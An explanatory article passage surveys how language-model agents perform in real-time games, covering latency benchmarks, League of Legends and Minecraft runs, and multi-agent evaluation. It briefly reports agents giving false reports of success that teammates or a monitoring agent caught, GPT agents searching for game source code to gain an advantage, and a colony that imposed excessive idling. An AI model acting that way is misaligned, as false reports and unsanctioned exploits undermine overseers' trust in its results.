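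An *agent framework*, software that gives a model a memory and lets it reason in several rounds before acting, showed a similar pattern. It increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's response time to 5.9 seconds. The model played better in turn-based games, only slightly better with 250-millisecond steps, and worse with 40-millisecond steps. The same framework can hurt a slow model but help a fast one. Qwen-3.5 9B ran on a local machine, and its response time rose only from about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Its cooperative score with 250-millisecond steps rose from 0.00 to 0.05, which is still very low.

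More information brought a similar trade-off. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received distances and sounds as well as the usual image and text, its turn-based cooperative score rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but its response time rose from 3.0 to 3.8 seconds. With 250-millisecond steps, the two scores were nearly the same, at 0.13 and 0.14. With text alone, the model responded in 1.5 seconds but scored only 0.08 because it lacked information it needed.

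These experiments give a limited picture of what language models can do. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' *thinking modes*, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. This saves time but may worsen the decisions, so the turn-based scores aren't an upper limit on the models' judgement. Agents couldn't send messages, so the cooperative level tested only silent coordination. All the models are older than the best of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may decide better or respond faster, but the published scores can't show by how much.

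### Slower decisions in League of Legends and Minecraft

Newer models also struggled in a commercial game. *LOLPlay* (Yu, November 2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in League of Legends while the game kept running. Each task gives the agent a different character and 5 to 20 minutes to reach a goal, such as buying an item, gaining levels or defeating an opponent. The agent sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. It can send several actions in one response, and a single click can make a character walk some distance, so slowness is less of a handicap than in ROAR.

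GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 9 of the 36 tasks (25%). Two experienced players together completed all 36, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how an average player would do. None of the models' 324 attempts met a requirement to defeat an enemy character or help a teammate do so, even though the computer-controlled opponents were on the beginner setting. Nearly all the successes came in tasks about collecting resources or developing the character.

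More reasoning did not help:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Average response time | Responses per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 7.5 s | 44 | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 8.4 s | 38 | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 16.7 s | 27 | 16.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 8.9 s | 43 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 10.3 s | 37 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Low | 2.8 s | 90 | 5.6% |
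| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | High | 4.7 s | 77 | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra's decline at high effort amounts to three tasks, so chance could explain it. Yu didn't run the tasks with the game paused, which would have shown how much of the difficulty came from delay. Speed alone isn't enough, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash responded more than twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra but completed far fewer tasks. In one recorded game, it kept clicking in the wrong places in the shop and was still at level 1 when it ran out of responses.

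In one extreme case, GPT-6 Astra took 144.6 seconds to respond to a screenshot of its character, Warwick, fighting monsters. By the next screenshot, Warwick had killed one of the monsters, died, and reappeared at the team's base, and the game was displaying an inactivity warning. The model had chosen to click on a spot in the fight, but in the new screenshot that spot was inside the warning box.

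TickingCollabBench, a set of Minecraft tasks that Yi and colleagues released in June 2026, directly compares paused and running games. Its agents receive lists of nearby objects instead of images, and ready-made code carries out their commands. A call to a model still took about 20 seconds on average, and the situation could become unrecoverable within 25 to 44 seconds, so the agents could often make only one or two decisions in that time.

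The table shows GPT-5.1's success rates under central planning, where one agent collects every agent's observations and gives the orders, and under separate planning, where the agents negotiate by message.

| Task | Average time to failure | Central, paused | Central, real time | Separate, paused | Separate, real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter before a disaster | 44 s | 42% | 15% | 24% | 2% |
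| Mine blocks before they vanish | 33 s | 62% | 5% | 54% | 0% |
| Defeat a boss and its helpers | 25 s | 28% | 6% | 40% | 3% |

Even with the game paused, GPT-5.1 succeeded much less often than a planner with hand-written rules and full knowledge of the task, which succeeded 91%, 80% and 59% of the time. This suggests that speed wasn't the only problem. The gap isn't an exact measure of poor judgement, though, because the planner knew things that the agents had to discover.

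Central planning kept its lead in real time in Minecraft, although it lost its advantage in ROAR. The difference probably comes from how much the separate agents had to communicate. ROAR's separate agents sent no messages, so central control could only add delay. In Minecraft, the separate agents had to propose plans and wait for replies, which could take longer than receiving an order.

### Small policies that can keep up

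These results could suggest that learned agents can't yet play a modern shooter in real time. Small networks trained for the purpose have done so for years. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent to play Counter-Strike: Global Offensive from the screen. The game ran too slowly for them to generate the vast amount of play that reinforcement learning needs, so they used *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. For recorded observations oᵢ and actions aᵢ, the training looks for the policy π that minimises

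Σ loss(aᵢ, π(oᵢ))

where the loss measures how far the policy's prediction is from what the person did. The choice of loss matters. When Pearce and Zhu penalised the squared error in mouse movement, an agent with two paths to choose from headed for a point midway between them, since that minimises the average error. They solved this by making the network choose from a fixed list of mouse movements instead.

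The researchers collected 95 hours of play by joining public matches as spectators. The recordings showed the screen but not which keys the players pressed, so the researchers wrote software to infer the players' actions from changes in speed, ammunition and other data. They trained an agent on this data, then trained it further on a few hours of precise recordings of one strong player. The finished agent chose 16 actions a second on an ordinary gaming graphics card and roughly matched the game's medium-difficulty bot.

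Pearce and Zhu's network played deathmatch, where players score by eliminating opponents and return after dying. They did not attempt the full competitive mode, which also requires long-term strategy and cooperation with teammates. Their result shows that a small network can see, aim and move quickly enough for a modern shooter, but not that it can play as part of a team.

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, extended the method to many games, using more than 8,300 hours of human play, almost ninety times as much as the earlier project. They trained networks of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters from scratch, because a large existing model adapted to the task would have been too slow for their target of 20 actions a second. On one high-end consumer graphics card, the smallest network processed 80 frames a second. The largest processed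 40, or one about every 25 milliseconds, which is shorter than ROAR's shortest step.

Behavioural cloning can teach an agent to repeat its previous action and make little use of the screen, even when the examples are good. People usually hold a key for many frames, so repetition correctly predicts most human actions. Yue and colleagues found that more data and larger networks reduced this problem. They also let people take over when an agent got stuck, and added recordings of these rescues to the training data. The recordings taught the agent how to recover from situations that skilled players rarely get into.

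Yue and colleagues report that their best model is competitive with people in a variety of 3D games, but they limit the claim to simple games that don't need complex planning. In their own small shooter, the score was hits on the enemy minus hits received. The smallest network averaged 25.3 and the largest 26.6, a difference well within the variation between matches. Size helped more clearly in a hovercraft race, where the average lap time fell from 41.1 to 36.8 seconds.

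ROAR provides some evidence that training can help a fast general-purpose model too. Gemma-4 E4B responded in about 0.06 seconds but scored zero on the single-agent level in real time. Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train it on that level for 30,000 steps, pausing the game for each decision. Its real-time score rose to 0.14 with 250-millisecond steps and 0.08 with 40-millisecond steps, while its response time barely changed. Both scores are well below the scripted bot's 0.37, but they show that skill learned in a paused game can partly carry over to a running one.

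### Letting a program act between decisions

A slow model can also write a fast program to play for it. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model send a list of actions or write a short program that reads the screen and keeps playing without the model. In one space shooter, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a program that located its ship and nearby bullets by colour and dodged while firing. A typical call to the model took 6.1 seconds, while the program could act about every 0.4 seconds.

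Zhao and colleagues tested a new system, AutoPILOT, on 120 browser games. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it won 68.6% of the time when the clock kept running during model calls, compared with 38.3% for VISTA, an earlier system that takes one action per call. In the forty games where doing nothing risks failure, AutoPILOT won 62.5% of the time and VISTA 16.7%. Pausing the clock during each call, which removes the delay, raised AutoPILOT's win rate in these games by about 11 percentage points, to 73.3%, and VISTA's by 40, to 56.7%.

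However, these were mostly single-player games that restarted after each loss, and the restarts account for most of AutoPILOT's advantage. In the dangerous games, it won on its first attempt 11.7% of the time, against 8.3% for VISTA. With up to twenty restarts, the figures were 54.2% and 15.8%. The model often had to lose several times before it had a working program that it could run at full speed. An agent cannot restart a ROAR match, and human opponents could learn to exploit a fixed program. Models have written programs for Minecraft characters, but nobody has yet shown that this approach works in a team shooter.

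### Does a real-time score measure judgement, speed or hardware?

The scores so far reflect both the quality of an agent's decisions and the time it takes to make them. Wang and colleagues separated the two by adding artificial delays to Qwen-3.5 27B without changing its network. The table compares the results with those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with 250-millisecond steps.

| Model | Typical response time | Cooperative score | Single-agent score |
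|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B with 0.25 s added | 0.5 s | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B with 1 s added | 1.2 s | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B with 3 s added | 3.2 s | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The drop in Qwen-3.5 27B's scores is strong evidence that delay itself hurts performance. With three extra seconds of delay, the model supplied a new action in 8% of steps, down from 74%.

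When Qwen-3.5 27B was delayed to roughly match Gemini 3.1 Pro's response time, it scored 0.02 on the cooperative level, compared with 0.13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This gap is much larger than the uncertainty in their average scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro made better decisions, and Qwen-3.5 27B led in the ordinary real-time test because it was faster. GPT-5.4 showed no such advantage in decision-making over Qwen-3.5 27B at a similar delay.

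Much of that speed came from the hardware. Qwen-3.5 27B ran locally on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. Requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 travelled over the internet to their developers' servers, where other customers' traffic could slow them down. If Qwen-3.5 27B had run on equipment that took a second longer, its cooperative score would have halved without any change to the model. A provider could also raise a model's score by giving its requests priority.

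Delay also makes a model's decisions both outdated and less frequent, and ROAR's experiment can't separate these effects. AutoPILOT's results suggest that the frequency of decisions matters. AutoPILOT won 22.5% of the dangerous games without programs or lists of actions, 50.8% with lists that ran without checking the screen, and 62.5% with both lists and programs. Having more actions per decision therefore helped a great deal even when those actions couldn't respond to anything new. Part of the gain came from saving calls to the model, though, since each game allowed only 100.

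How much a faster model helps also depends on this kind of software. Zhao and colleagues simulated different writing speeds in the 80 games that keep moving while the agent thinks. At 200 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, VISTA won 38.8% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 57.5% when the clock was paused. AutoPILOT won 55.0% at only 10 tokens a second and 63.8% at 200, because a program runs at the same speed however long the model took to write it.

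A real-time score is the right measure of whether a complete system can take part in a live match, since players have to put up with its delays whatever their cause. To compare the models' judgement, researchers also need scores from a paused game and from matches with equal delays. If they published response times and a test with several added delays, as Wang and colleagues did for Qwen-3.5 27B, readers could estimate how the same model might do on faster or slower hardware.

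## What have teams of language models done in Minecraft?

Minecraft also keeps running while a model thinks, but delays do less harm than in a shooter. A model can also write a short program that digs, walks or fights while the model plans the next step. In September and October 2026, agents based on language models reached the end of the game, once as a team of four. Other recent attempts went badly. A single agent lost its equipment and went back to farming, and a colony of fifty agents spent much of three hours rationing food. These runs used different models, controls and goals, so they are better evidence of what such agents can do than of what teamwork adds.

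### The way to the Ender Dragon

Several players can join the same Minecraft world through a server. Each player has their own health, hunger and items. Players can type messages to one another and share items through chests. Monsters appear in the dark. A player who dies drops everything they are carrying and reappears at the last bed they slept in. The items vanish after five minutes unless someone picks them up.

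Nobody has to pursue any particular goal, but the game does have an ending, which players reach by killing a monster called the Ender Dragon. The usual route is:

1. Collect wood, stone and food, then smelt iron and make better tools.
2. Build a frame of obsidian, a hard rock, and light it to open a portal to the Nether, a more dangerous world.
3. In the Nether, take blaze rods from the monsters that guard its fortresses. Collect ender pearls from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport.
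4. Combine the two materials into Eyes of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground building with another portal.
5. Put eyes into the empty places in that portal's frame and enter the End, where the dragon lives.
6. Destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon, then kill it.

In 2022, the MineDojo task collection listed defeating Minecraft's dragon, starting with no items, as one of its moonshot goals. Each step toward the dragon needs something from an earlier one, so a death at the wrong moment can undo hours of work.

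### Four agents and one paragraph of instructions

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which four copies of a general-purpose coding agent beat the game in a randomly generated world. Each copy ran the company's Gemini 4 Argon model. They killed the dragon 27 hours and 14 minutes after running their first program. By then they had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

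The agents played through code and text, without seeing the screen. Each wrote a short JavaScript program, such as one that walks to a place and mines all the iron within sixteen blocks. Mineflayer, a software library that many Minecraft testbeds use, ran each program. The agent then read the text it returned, such as its character's position and inventory or an error message, and wrote another program. Half of the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds. Each character had a program running about 40% of the time. For the rest, its agent was reading, thinking or writing while the game continued.

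The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game, which stated the goal, allowed any method within the rules and left them to decide how to share the work. Longer general instructions, also used for other kinds of work, told them to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. The researchers added no strategy or ready-made skills. The agents could also talk through the game's chat, which reached everyone.

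A fifth agent, the Observer, monitored the logs for cheating or false reports but never played. It found no cheating, and neither did the researchers when they reviewed a sample of the logs. The server's record confirms the win.

### How the agents divided the work

Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour. Another, auratian, replied with a different plan within a minute, and the agents soon settled into roles. The agent gyldenia searched for food and other supplies, bulicame mined for diamonds, janesick turned iron ore into tools, and auratian prepared the portal. They lit it after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

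The agents changed roles as the work changed. gyldenia first gathered food and later destroyed six of the ten crystals, while janesick found the Nether fortress and worked out where the stronghold was. The agents also shared what they learned. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items. Across all four agents, 655 programs include a fix for it.

The best example of useful communication came when auratian drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. Both auratian and janesick told bulicame, who was eight metres away, exactly where the eyes were and the minute they would vanish. With two and a half minutes left, bulicame picked up all twelve, which saved the team from having to collect the materials again.

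Messages also helped correct false reports. One second after burning to death, janesick announced that it was coming back with twelve portions of blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Another agent, auratian, withdrew its own false report of success.

This is good evidence that the agents divided the work and could help one another, but weaker evidence that they would have done so without being told, because the instructions listed the team members and mentioned sharing the work. The four agents also ran on the same model, so they probably favored similar plans. It is unclear whether they could have cooperated equally well with a different model or with people.

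### Where the time went

| Milestone | Time into the run |
|---|---|
| First proposal of roles | 10 min |
| Nether portal lit | 1 h 42 min |
| Fifteen ender pearls collected | about 5 h 30 min |
| Position of the stronghold calculated | 10 h 46 min |
| Portal to the End lit | 13 h 17 min |
| Last healing crystal destroyed | 26 h 35 min |
| Dragon killed | 27 h 14 min |

The team had little trouble in the ordinary world. Most of the first long delay came in the Nether, where the agents took more than six hours to get blaze powder back through the portal. Besides janesick's fatal fire, a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. The agents handled the Endermen much better. They built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, which Endermen are too tall to enter, and attacked from inside.

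Slightly more than half of the run came after the agents opened the portal to the End. The dragon killed them 69 times. They learned to stay off the arrival platform and approach only when the dragon perched. When it got stuck, they all jumped into the void so that the empty End would unload and reset the dragon. About 21 hours into the run, auratian finally pointed out that the crystals were healing the dragon back to full health. It also found a way to reach them, by stacking dirt beside each pillar and punching the crystal at the top.

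Minecraft players commonly know what the crystals do, and Faldor and colleagues say that the model knew a lot about the game before the run. The delay therefore looks more like a failure to use knowledge at the right time than a lack of knowledge. Once the agents concentrated on the crystals, they destroyed all ten in four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

The four players died a total of 605 times, or one death every 2.7 minutes on average, mostly because of monsters. Another sign of inefficiency is that 22% of the programs ended in an error. The team succeeded partly because it could keep going after frequent failures, since dead players returned to the game and the shared chests and notes survived.

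The run cost about $520 at the model's introductory list price, or $1,040 at the standard price. Human players take a median of 45 hours to finish the game's main story, according to HowLongToBeat, and the speed record for finishing a random world is under seven minutes. Neither time is a fair comparison, because four agents playing for 27 hours amount to about 109 player-hours, and many people who take 45 hours are presumably not hurrying.

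### What the interface did for the agents

Some of the team's ability came from Mineflayer. It gave the agents exact information about nearby blocks and creatures, even behind solid rock, so they could find ore that a person would have to dig for. It also gave them the dragon's internal state, including a number for its current phase of behaviour. A pathfinding add-on planned routes around obstacles. A human player has to do some of this by eye and can't do the rest.

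The search for the stronghold shows how much exact data can help. From two different places, janesick threw an Eye of Ender and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds. Each flight gave a starting point P and a direction U on the map, and the stronghold should lie where the two lines cross:

P₁ + t₁U₁ = P₂ + t₂U₂

Here t₁ and t₂ are the unknown distances along the lines. The map has two coordinates, so this gives two equations for two unknowns. For the first line, P₁ was (17.5, −164.5) and U₁ was (0.324, −0.946), and the solution put the crossing 1,280 metres along it, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 metres from the estimate. Human players use the same method, but a player who misreads the direction on the screen by five degrees will be more than 100 metres off the line at that distance.

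The agent made a good decision to do the calculation and did it itself, but the interface supplied the precise measurements. An agent working from images would have had to track a small moving object before doing any geometry.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They also list the Easy difficulty setting, on which monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player, and six server restarts, which paused the world for about twenty minutes in all. The most important limit is that they did only one run. It was the first they launched, so they didn't pick a lucky success out of many failures, but one success in one attempt is statistically consistent with a success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

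### One agent at an ordinary screen

A month earlier, in a 141-hour test, the company Vals AI had let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play alone through ordinary computer control, without a library to turn its programs into moves. Tom's Hardware reported that Astra got further than any earlier AI system (*'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*).

Astra had put its most valuable equipment in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest and Astra's bed, where it would have returned after dying. Astra discovered the loss later, then spent several hours farming potatoes and never recovered its earlier progress.

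The behaviour doesn't have to be the very human lapse in motivation that the article describes. An agent with no equipment has reason to secure a safe supply of food, such as potatoes, before it goes exploring. A model can also repeat a routine because it keeps working, or because the earlier goal has dropped out of the text the model is working from. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to restart the agent from the same point several times, with and without a reminder of the goal.

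A lack of teammates may not explain why Astra failed. The DeepMind team also lost valuable items, and a partner sometimes rescued them, but Astra's run differed from the team's in other ways too. Faldor and colleagues also cite a community project, AI Bengineering, in which one Claude Opus 5 agent reportedly killed the dragon on September 15, 2026, the day before the article about Astra came out.

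| | DeepMind | Vals AI | AI Bengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
| Players | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Interface | Programs the agents wrote for Mineflayer | Ordinary computer control | 37 high-level Minecraft tools |
| Result | Killed the dragon | Stalled after losing its items | Killed the dragon |

The Claude agent played on Normal, a harder setting than DeepMind's. Finishing the game therefore doesn't require a team, at least when the agent has convenient tools. Across the two successful agents and the unsuccessful one, success corresponded to the interface rather than the number of players. This is consistent with the interface mattering more, but three runs with three different models aren't enough to establish that. Another community project killed the dragon using one model to plan and another to choose actions. However, it played on the Peaceful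 setting, which removes most of the danger, and in a fixed world known to suit fast play.

Experiments that keep the model the same give better evidence about interfaces. In the browser games from the previous section, GPT-6.1 Sol won nearly twice as often when it could write programs as when it had to choose one action at a time. No such comparison exists for the whole of Minecraft.

### How to measure the value of the team

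A proper test would use one model throughout and vary two things, the number of agents and the interface:

| | Mineflayer | Screen, keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A | B |
| Four agents | C | D |

Every group would play the same generated worlds at the same difficulty and time limit. Comparing A with C would show what a team adds for agents that write programs, and comparing A with B would show how much the interface matters for a lone agent. Comparing the A–B gap with the C–D gap would show whether the interface matters less for a team. DeepMind's run belongs in C and Astra's in B, so they differ in interface and in whether the agent has a team, as well as in model.

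However, four agents also get four times as much playing time and computing. Suppose a lone agent wins within the time limit with probability p. If four such agents play in separate worlds and never meet, the chance that at least one of them wins is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If a single agent succeeds with probability p = 0.3, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed 76% of the time. A team of four therefore has to succeed more often than that before its results are evidence of useful cooperation.

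Researchers could add a group of four agents that share a world but have no chat or shared notes. These agents could still use one another's portals and chests, so comparing them with a normal team would show the value of communication alone. AgentWorld made this comparison in a flat world, where messages more than doubled the success rate. Recording the time taken to reach each milestone would also help, because final wins are rare and carry little information, while a delay in the Nether or the End shows where teammates make a difference.

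Such a study looks affordable. At the introductory price, ten team runs like DeepMind's would cost about $5,200, and ten groups of four separate agents should cost roughly the same. Having the agents play from the screen could cost more, because the model has to process images and choose many more small actions.

### KradleBench and the expert in second place

A benchmark with fixed tasks avoids some of these problems. Kradle runs a platform where people can build Minecraft agents, set them challenges and let them compete or collaborate. Its KradleBench, from November 2026, has five tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor of the model in Vals AI's test, came first overall. An expert human came second but was far ahead in combat.

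A ranking like this depends on how the benchmark combines the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80 on each of four tests and 40 on combat, while a person scores 65 on each of the four and 95 on combat. With equal weights, the model leads 72 to 71. If combat counts double, the person leads 75 to 67. Neither weighting is wrong, but they measure different things, so the five separate results are more useful than the total.

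Slow responses could explain the gap in combat, since models in ROAR played much worse once their opponents no longer waited for them. Poor aim or bad tactics could also explain it, and a test with the game paused would help to tell these causes apart. A single expert is weak evidence about people in general. Another expert might have come first, or third behind a second model.

### Fifty agents and too little food

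DeepMind's team was small and had a clear endpoint. In *Agents in Games* (2026), the start-up investor Y Combinator worked with Olam Labs, which builds environments for multi-agent research, to test a much larger group with a vague goal. They put fifty GPT-6.1 Sol agents into a survival world for three hours and told them to "Build a thriving civilization." The agents could send one another direct messages, look up everyone's names in a directory and keep files on a shared machine. They acted through tools based on Mineflayer, in software partly inspired by the platform behind MineCollab.

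There were so many agents that they cut down nearly every tree near the starting point within 90 seconds. Each had apparently chosen the same obvious first job, and the colony was soon short of wood. An agent called Ada wrote a shared plan for the others to replant saplings and look for trees further away.

Ada seems to have become the leader because her name came first in the directory. Other agents began to ask her for approval, and her plans then gave them more reason to do so. Her leadership could easily be an accident of the set-up, which researchers could check by giving each agent the names in a different order.

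The logs are the firmest evidence of what followed. They record 34 deaths, 22 of them in the first twenty minutes, which included the first night. The death rate fell from 1.3 per agent per hour in those twenty minutes to about 0.09 afterwards. As the death rate fell, the agents became much more cautious, giving up ambitious jobs and gathering in shelters at night. After the third night, Ada told them to stop unnecessary digging, building and distant scouting, and to stay idle in closed, lit shelters until they had a short, productive task.

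Y Combinator attributes the caution to the early deaths. That is plausible, but the agents had also built shelters by then and were short of food, and either could have kept them indoors. The caution was probably excessive, because an agent that died lost only the items it was carrying. Under Minecraft's ordinary rules, a player comes back with full health and a full food bar, so a starving agent carrying nothing would have benefited from dying. DeepMind's agents used this kind of reasoning when they jumped into the void, and they died about 24 times as often per hour of play as the fifty agents did.

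Food rationing became a large part of the colony's work. An agent called Ines kept a queue of hungry agents and approved withdrawals from the chests. An hour into the run, Ines allowed another agent, Lorcan, to take one cooked cod, and told Lorcan to eat it and then avoid optional mining. According to *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, four agents spent eleven minutes deciding which single agent could fertilise a wheat field.

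The fifty agents sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour, compared with about two per agent per hour in DeepMind's team. Part of the difference is that one line in DeepMind's game chat reached the whole team, while an agent in the colony had to send many direct messages to tell everyone something, unless it used a shared file. Still, the colony's messages were often about permission for very small actions, and it's hard to see how those were worth sending.

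Press reports called the experiment a failure. The colony didn't thrive, but the goal had no scoring rule, and the experiment was one run of one model. The counts of deaths and messages are measurements of that run, while the fertiliser debate is an anecdote that doesn't show how much of the three hours went on such discussions. A useful follow-up would give groups of five, ten, twenty-five and fifty the same land per agent, to separate shortage of land from difficulty of coordination, and measure the food each group produces. In MineCollab, success fell as teams grew from two agents to five, so there is some reason to expect the largest group to do worst.

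### GPT-6.1 Sol against Claude Opus 5.5

Y Combinator and Olam Labs also had ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents play against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which players can keep returning after death as long as their team's bed survives. 凤凰网 reports that the GPT team attacked more and used more complicated tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended.

The most interesting difference appeared when a software fault disabled the tool for breaking blocks. GPT agents diagnosed the problem and shared a workaround with their teammates, while some Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. Because this accident affected part of the contest, the match measured how the agents handled a broken tool as well as how they played Bed Wars. Researchers could study the difference properly by introducing the same fault at a set time in many matches.

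The teams then played Mindustry, a game of factories, armies and defensive towers that players see from above, with fifty agents a side. GPT-6.1 Sol won six of the seven matches. The sample is small, and two equally good teams would produce a score at least this lopsided, in either direction, about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's chance of winning a match runs from roughly 42% to nearly 100%. The hundred agents in each match don't make the sample larger, because each match has only one winner.

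The researchers compared the GPT team to a swarm, with finely divided tasks and constant messages. They thought the Claude team worked more as if it had a single leader, though it reached agreement fairly democratically. They concluded that the swarm style gave steadier results in a game that demands quick reactions. That may be true, but the two teams also used different models, which could differ in speed, knowledge of Mindustry or skill at giving commands. To test the style itself, two teams using the same model could play each other, one organised in each way.

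In the survival world, the same GPT model had spent its time on permits and rations, so its aggression in Bed Wars is unlikely to be a fixed trait. The goal probably mattered a great deal. A contest rewards attacking an opponent, while a colony with no opponent and too little food gives agents more reason to be careful.

ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), an AI-written summary of a ZDNet article, also reports that the GPT agents looked for the games' source code to gain an advantage, while the Claude agents did not exploit the game mechanics. It doesn't establish how many agents looked for the code or whether doing so affected a result. Whether this was cheating depends on the rules. Reading the code broke the terms of the test if the agents were supposed to learn from play, but if they were allowed to use any information they could find, it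 was resourceful, and human players often study guides for the same purpose.

A win that relies on the source code partly reflects skill at finding and reading software. DeepMind was more careful about this. It told its agents not to exploit flaws in the game or the evaluation, and Faldor and colleagues checked the programs for network requests and references to web sources and found none. In a contest between models, researchers could run one set of matches with the code available to both sides and another with it blocked, and report the scores separately.

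## What do these games leave out?

Quake's scoreboard shows who won and roughly how busy each player was, but not how the team won. Suppose the blue team beats the red team by five flags to three, and the two blue players have 40 points each. One captured three flags, while the other captured two and tagged more opponents. The scoreboard doesn't show whether they had divided the work, or whether one of them got through a gap in a wall that the map's designer had overlooked. The professional testers beat FTW on a fixed map by planning, but better aim could have produced the same score.

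Researchers could answer some of these questions with a fuller record of the match. Jaderberg and colleagues used the complete state of the game to study how their agents behaved. Other things are missing from the game itself, so researchers can't get them from any record.

### Somebody else has chosen the goal

Players in capture the flag don't have to decide what their goal is, because the rules define winning. FTW's designers also decided which events were good or bad. By contrast, the members of a town council that can afford a clinic or a road, but not both, have to agree on what they are trying to achieve, and they have no final score to judge the result by.

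Y Combinator's Minecraft colony came closer to this, because its agents had instructions only to build a thriving civilization. But nobody could say exactly how well they did. Researchers need a score to compare agents, and once agents train or plan for that score, it becomes their goal.

### The teams have nothing to bargain about

When two teams play to win, their rewards add up to zero, so any deal that helps one team hurts the other. A deal can help everyone when interests partly overlap, as they do for fishing crews that share a lake. Each crew earns more this week by catching more, but they all lose if the fish run out, so each has reason to agree to limits and to check that the others keep to them.

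Capture the flag lacks such deals because of its scoring. Suppose two teams could agree not to tag each other's flag carriers, with these invented results:

| | Red keeps the truce | Red attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps the truce | Blue 20 flags, red 20 | Blue 1, red 25 |
| Blue attacks | Blue 25, red 1 | Blue 3, red 3 |

Under the usual rules of capture the flag, 20–20 and 3–3 are both draws, so neither team gains from a truce. If each team instead earned a point for every flag it captured, both would prefer a truce that gave them 20 points each to a contest that gave them 3, but each could get 25 by breaking the truce. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Each team would then have reason to promise a truce and to doubt the other's promise.

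Games with more than two sides allow some deals. In ROAR's competitive level, two of the four players could gain by leaving each other alone until the other two are eliminated. But Wang and colleagues gave the agents no way to send messages, so they could not propose a truce in words.

### Losses and reputations do not last

A tagged player in capture the flag returns after a delay. If the delay and the walk back take ten seconds, the team loses ten of its 600 player-seconds, or less than 2%, so a good chance at a flag is worth the risk of being tagged. A crash in a self-driving car is far more serious, and an agent that has learned to accept frequent failures could be dangerous on the road. DeepMind's Minecraft team killed the dragon despite 605 deaths. With only one life each, agents that played the same way would probably have failed early, though agents trained with that limit might have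 learned to be more careful.

Capture-the-flag matches are also short, and DeepMind drew new players for each one. Companies that buy from each other for years can reward a reliable partner and avoid one that has cheated them. The truce shows why this matters. In a single match, breaking it pays 25 instead of 20. Now suppose that after every match the teams meet again with probability δ, and that they fight in all later matches once either has broken the truce. Keeping it is at least as good if

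20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 25 + 3δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 5/22, or about 23%. But the teams must be able to recognise each other and remember what happened. An agent that meets strangers every five minutes has no use for a reputation.

Some online games have worlds that continue for years. Google DeepMind is using one of them, the space game EVE Online, to study lasting memory and long-term planning, according to *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (Scarr, 2026).

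### The players come from the same small group

FTW's matches had four players, all from a population of thirty that had trained together. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this kind of training with the problem facing a maker of self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Its cars have to cope with human drivers and rival companies' cars, and the roads must still work if every car behaves like the company's own.

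Minecraft can accommodate larger groups. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes MineLand, which supports up to 64 agents that must cooperate to meet their physical needs. But if the agents are all copies of one model, even a large group doesn't test how well they cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### Melting Pot adds strangers and mixed motives

Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot to test how well agents do with players they have never met. Each test, called a *scenario*, combines a *substrate* (the map and its rules) with a *background population* of other players. Agents can train on the substrate without limit, but they meet the background players only in the test. The score is the average reward of the tested agents only.

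The tested agents are the majority in *resident* scenarios, where they have to cope with a few unfamiliar players, and the minority in *visitor* scenarios, where they may have to fit in with the other players' customs. In *universalization* scenarios, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

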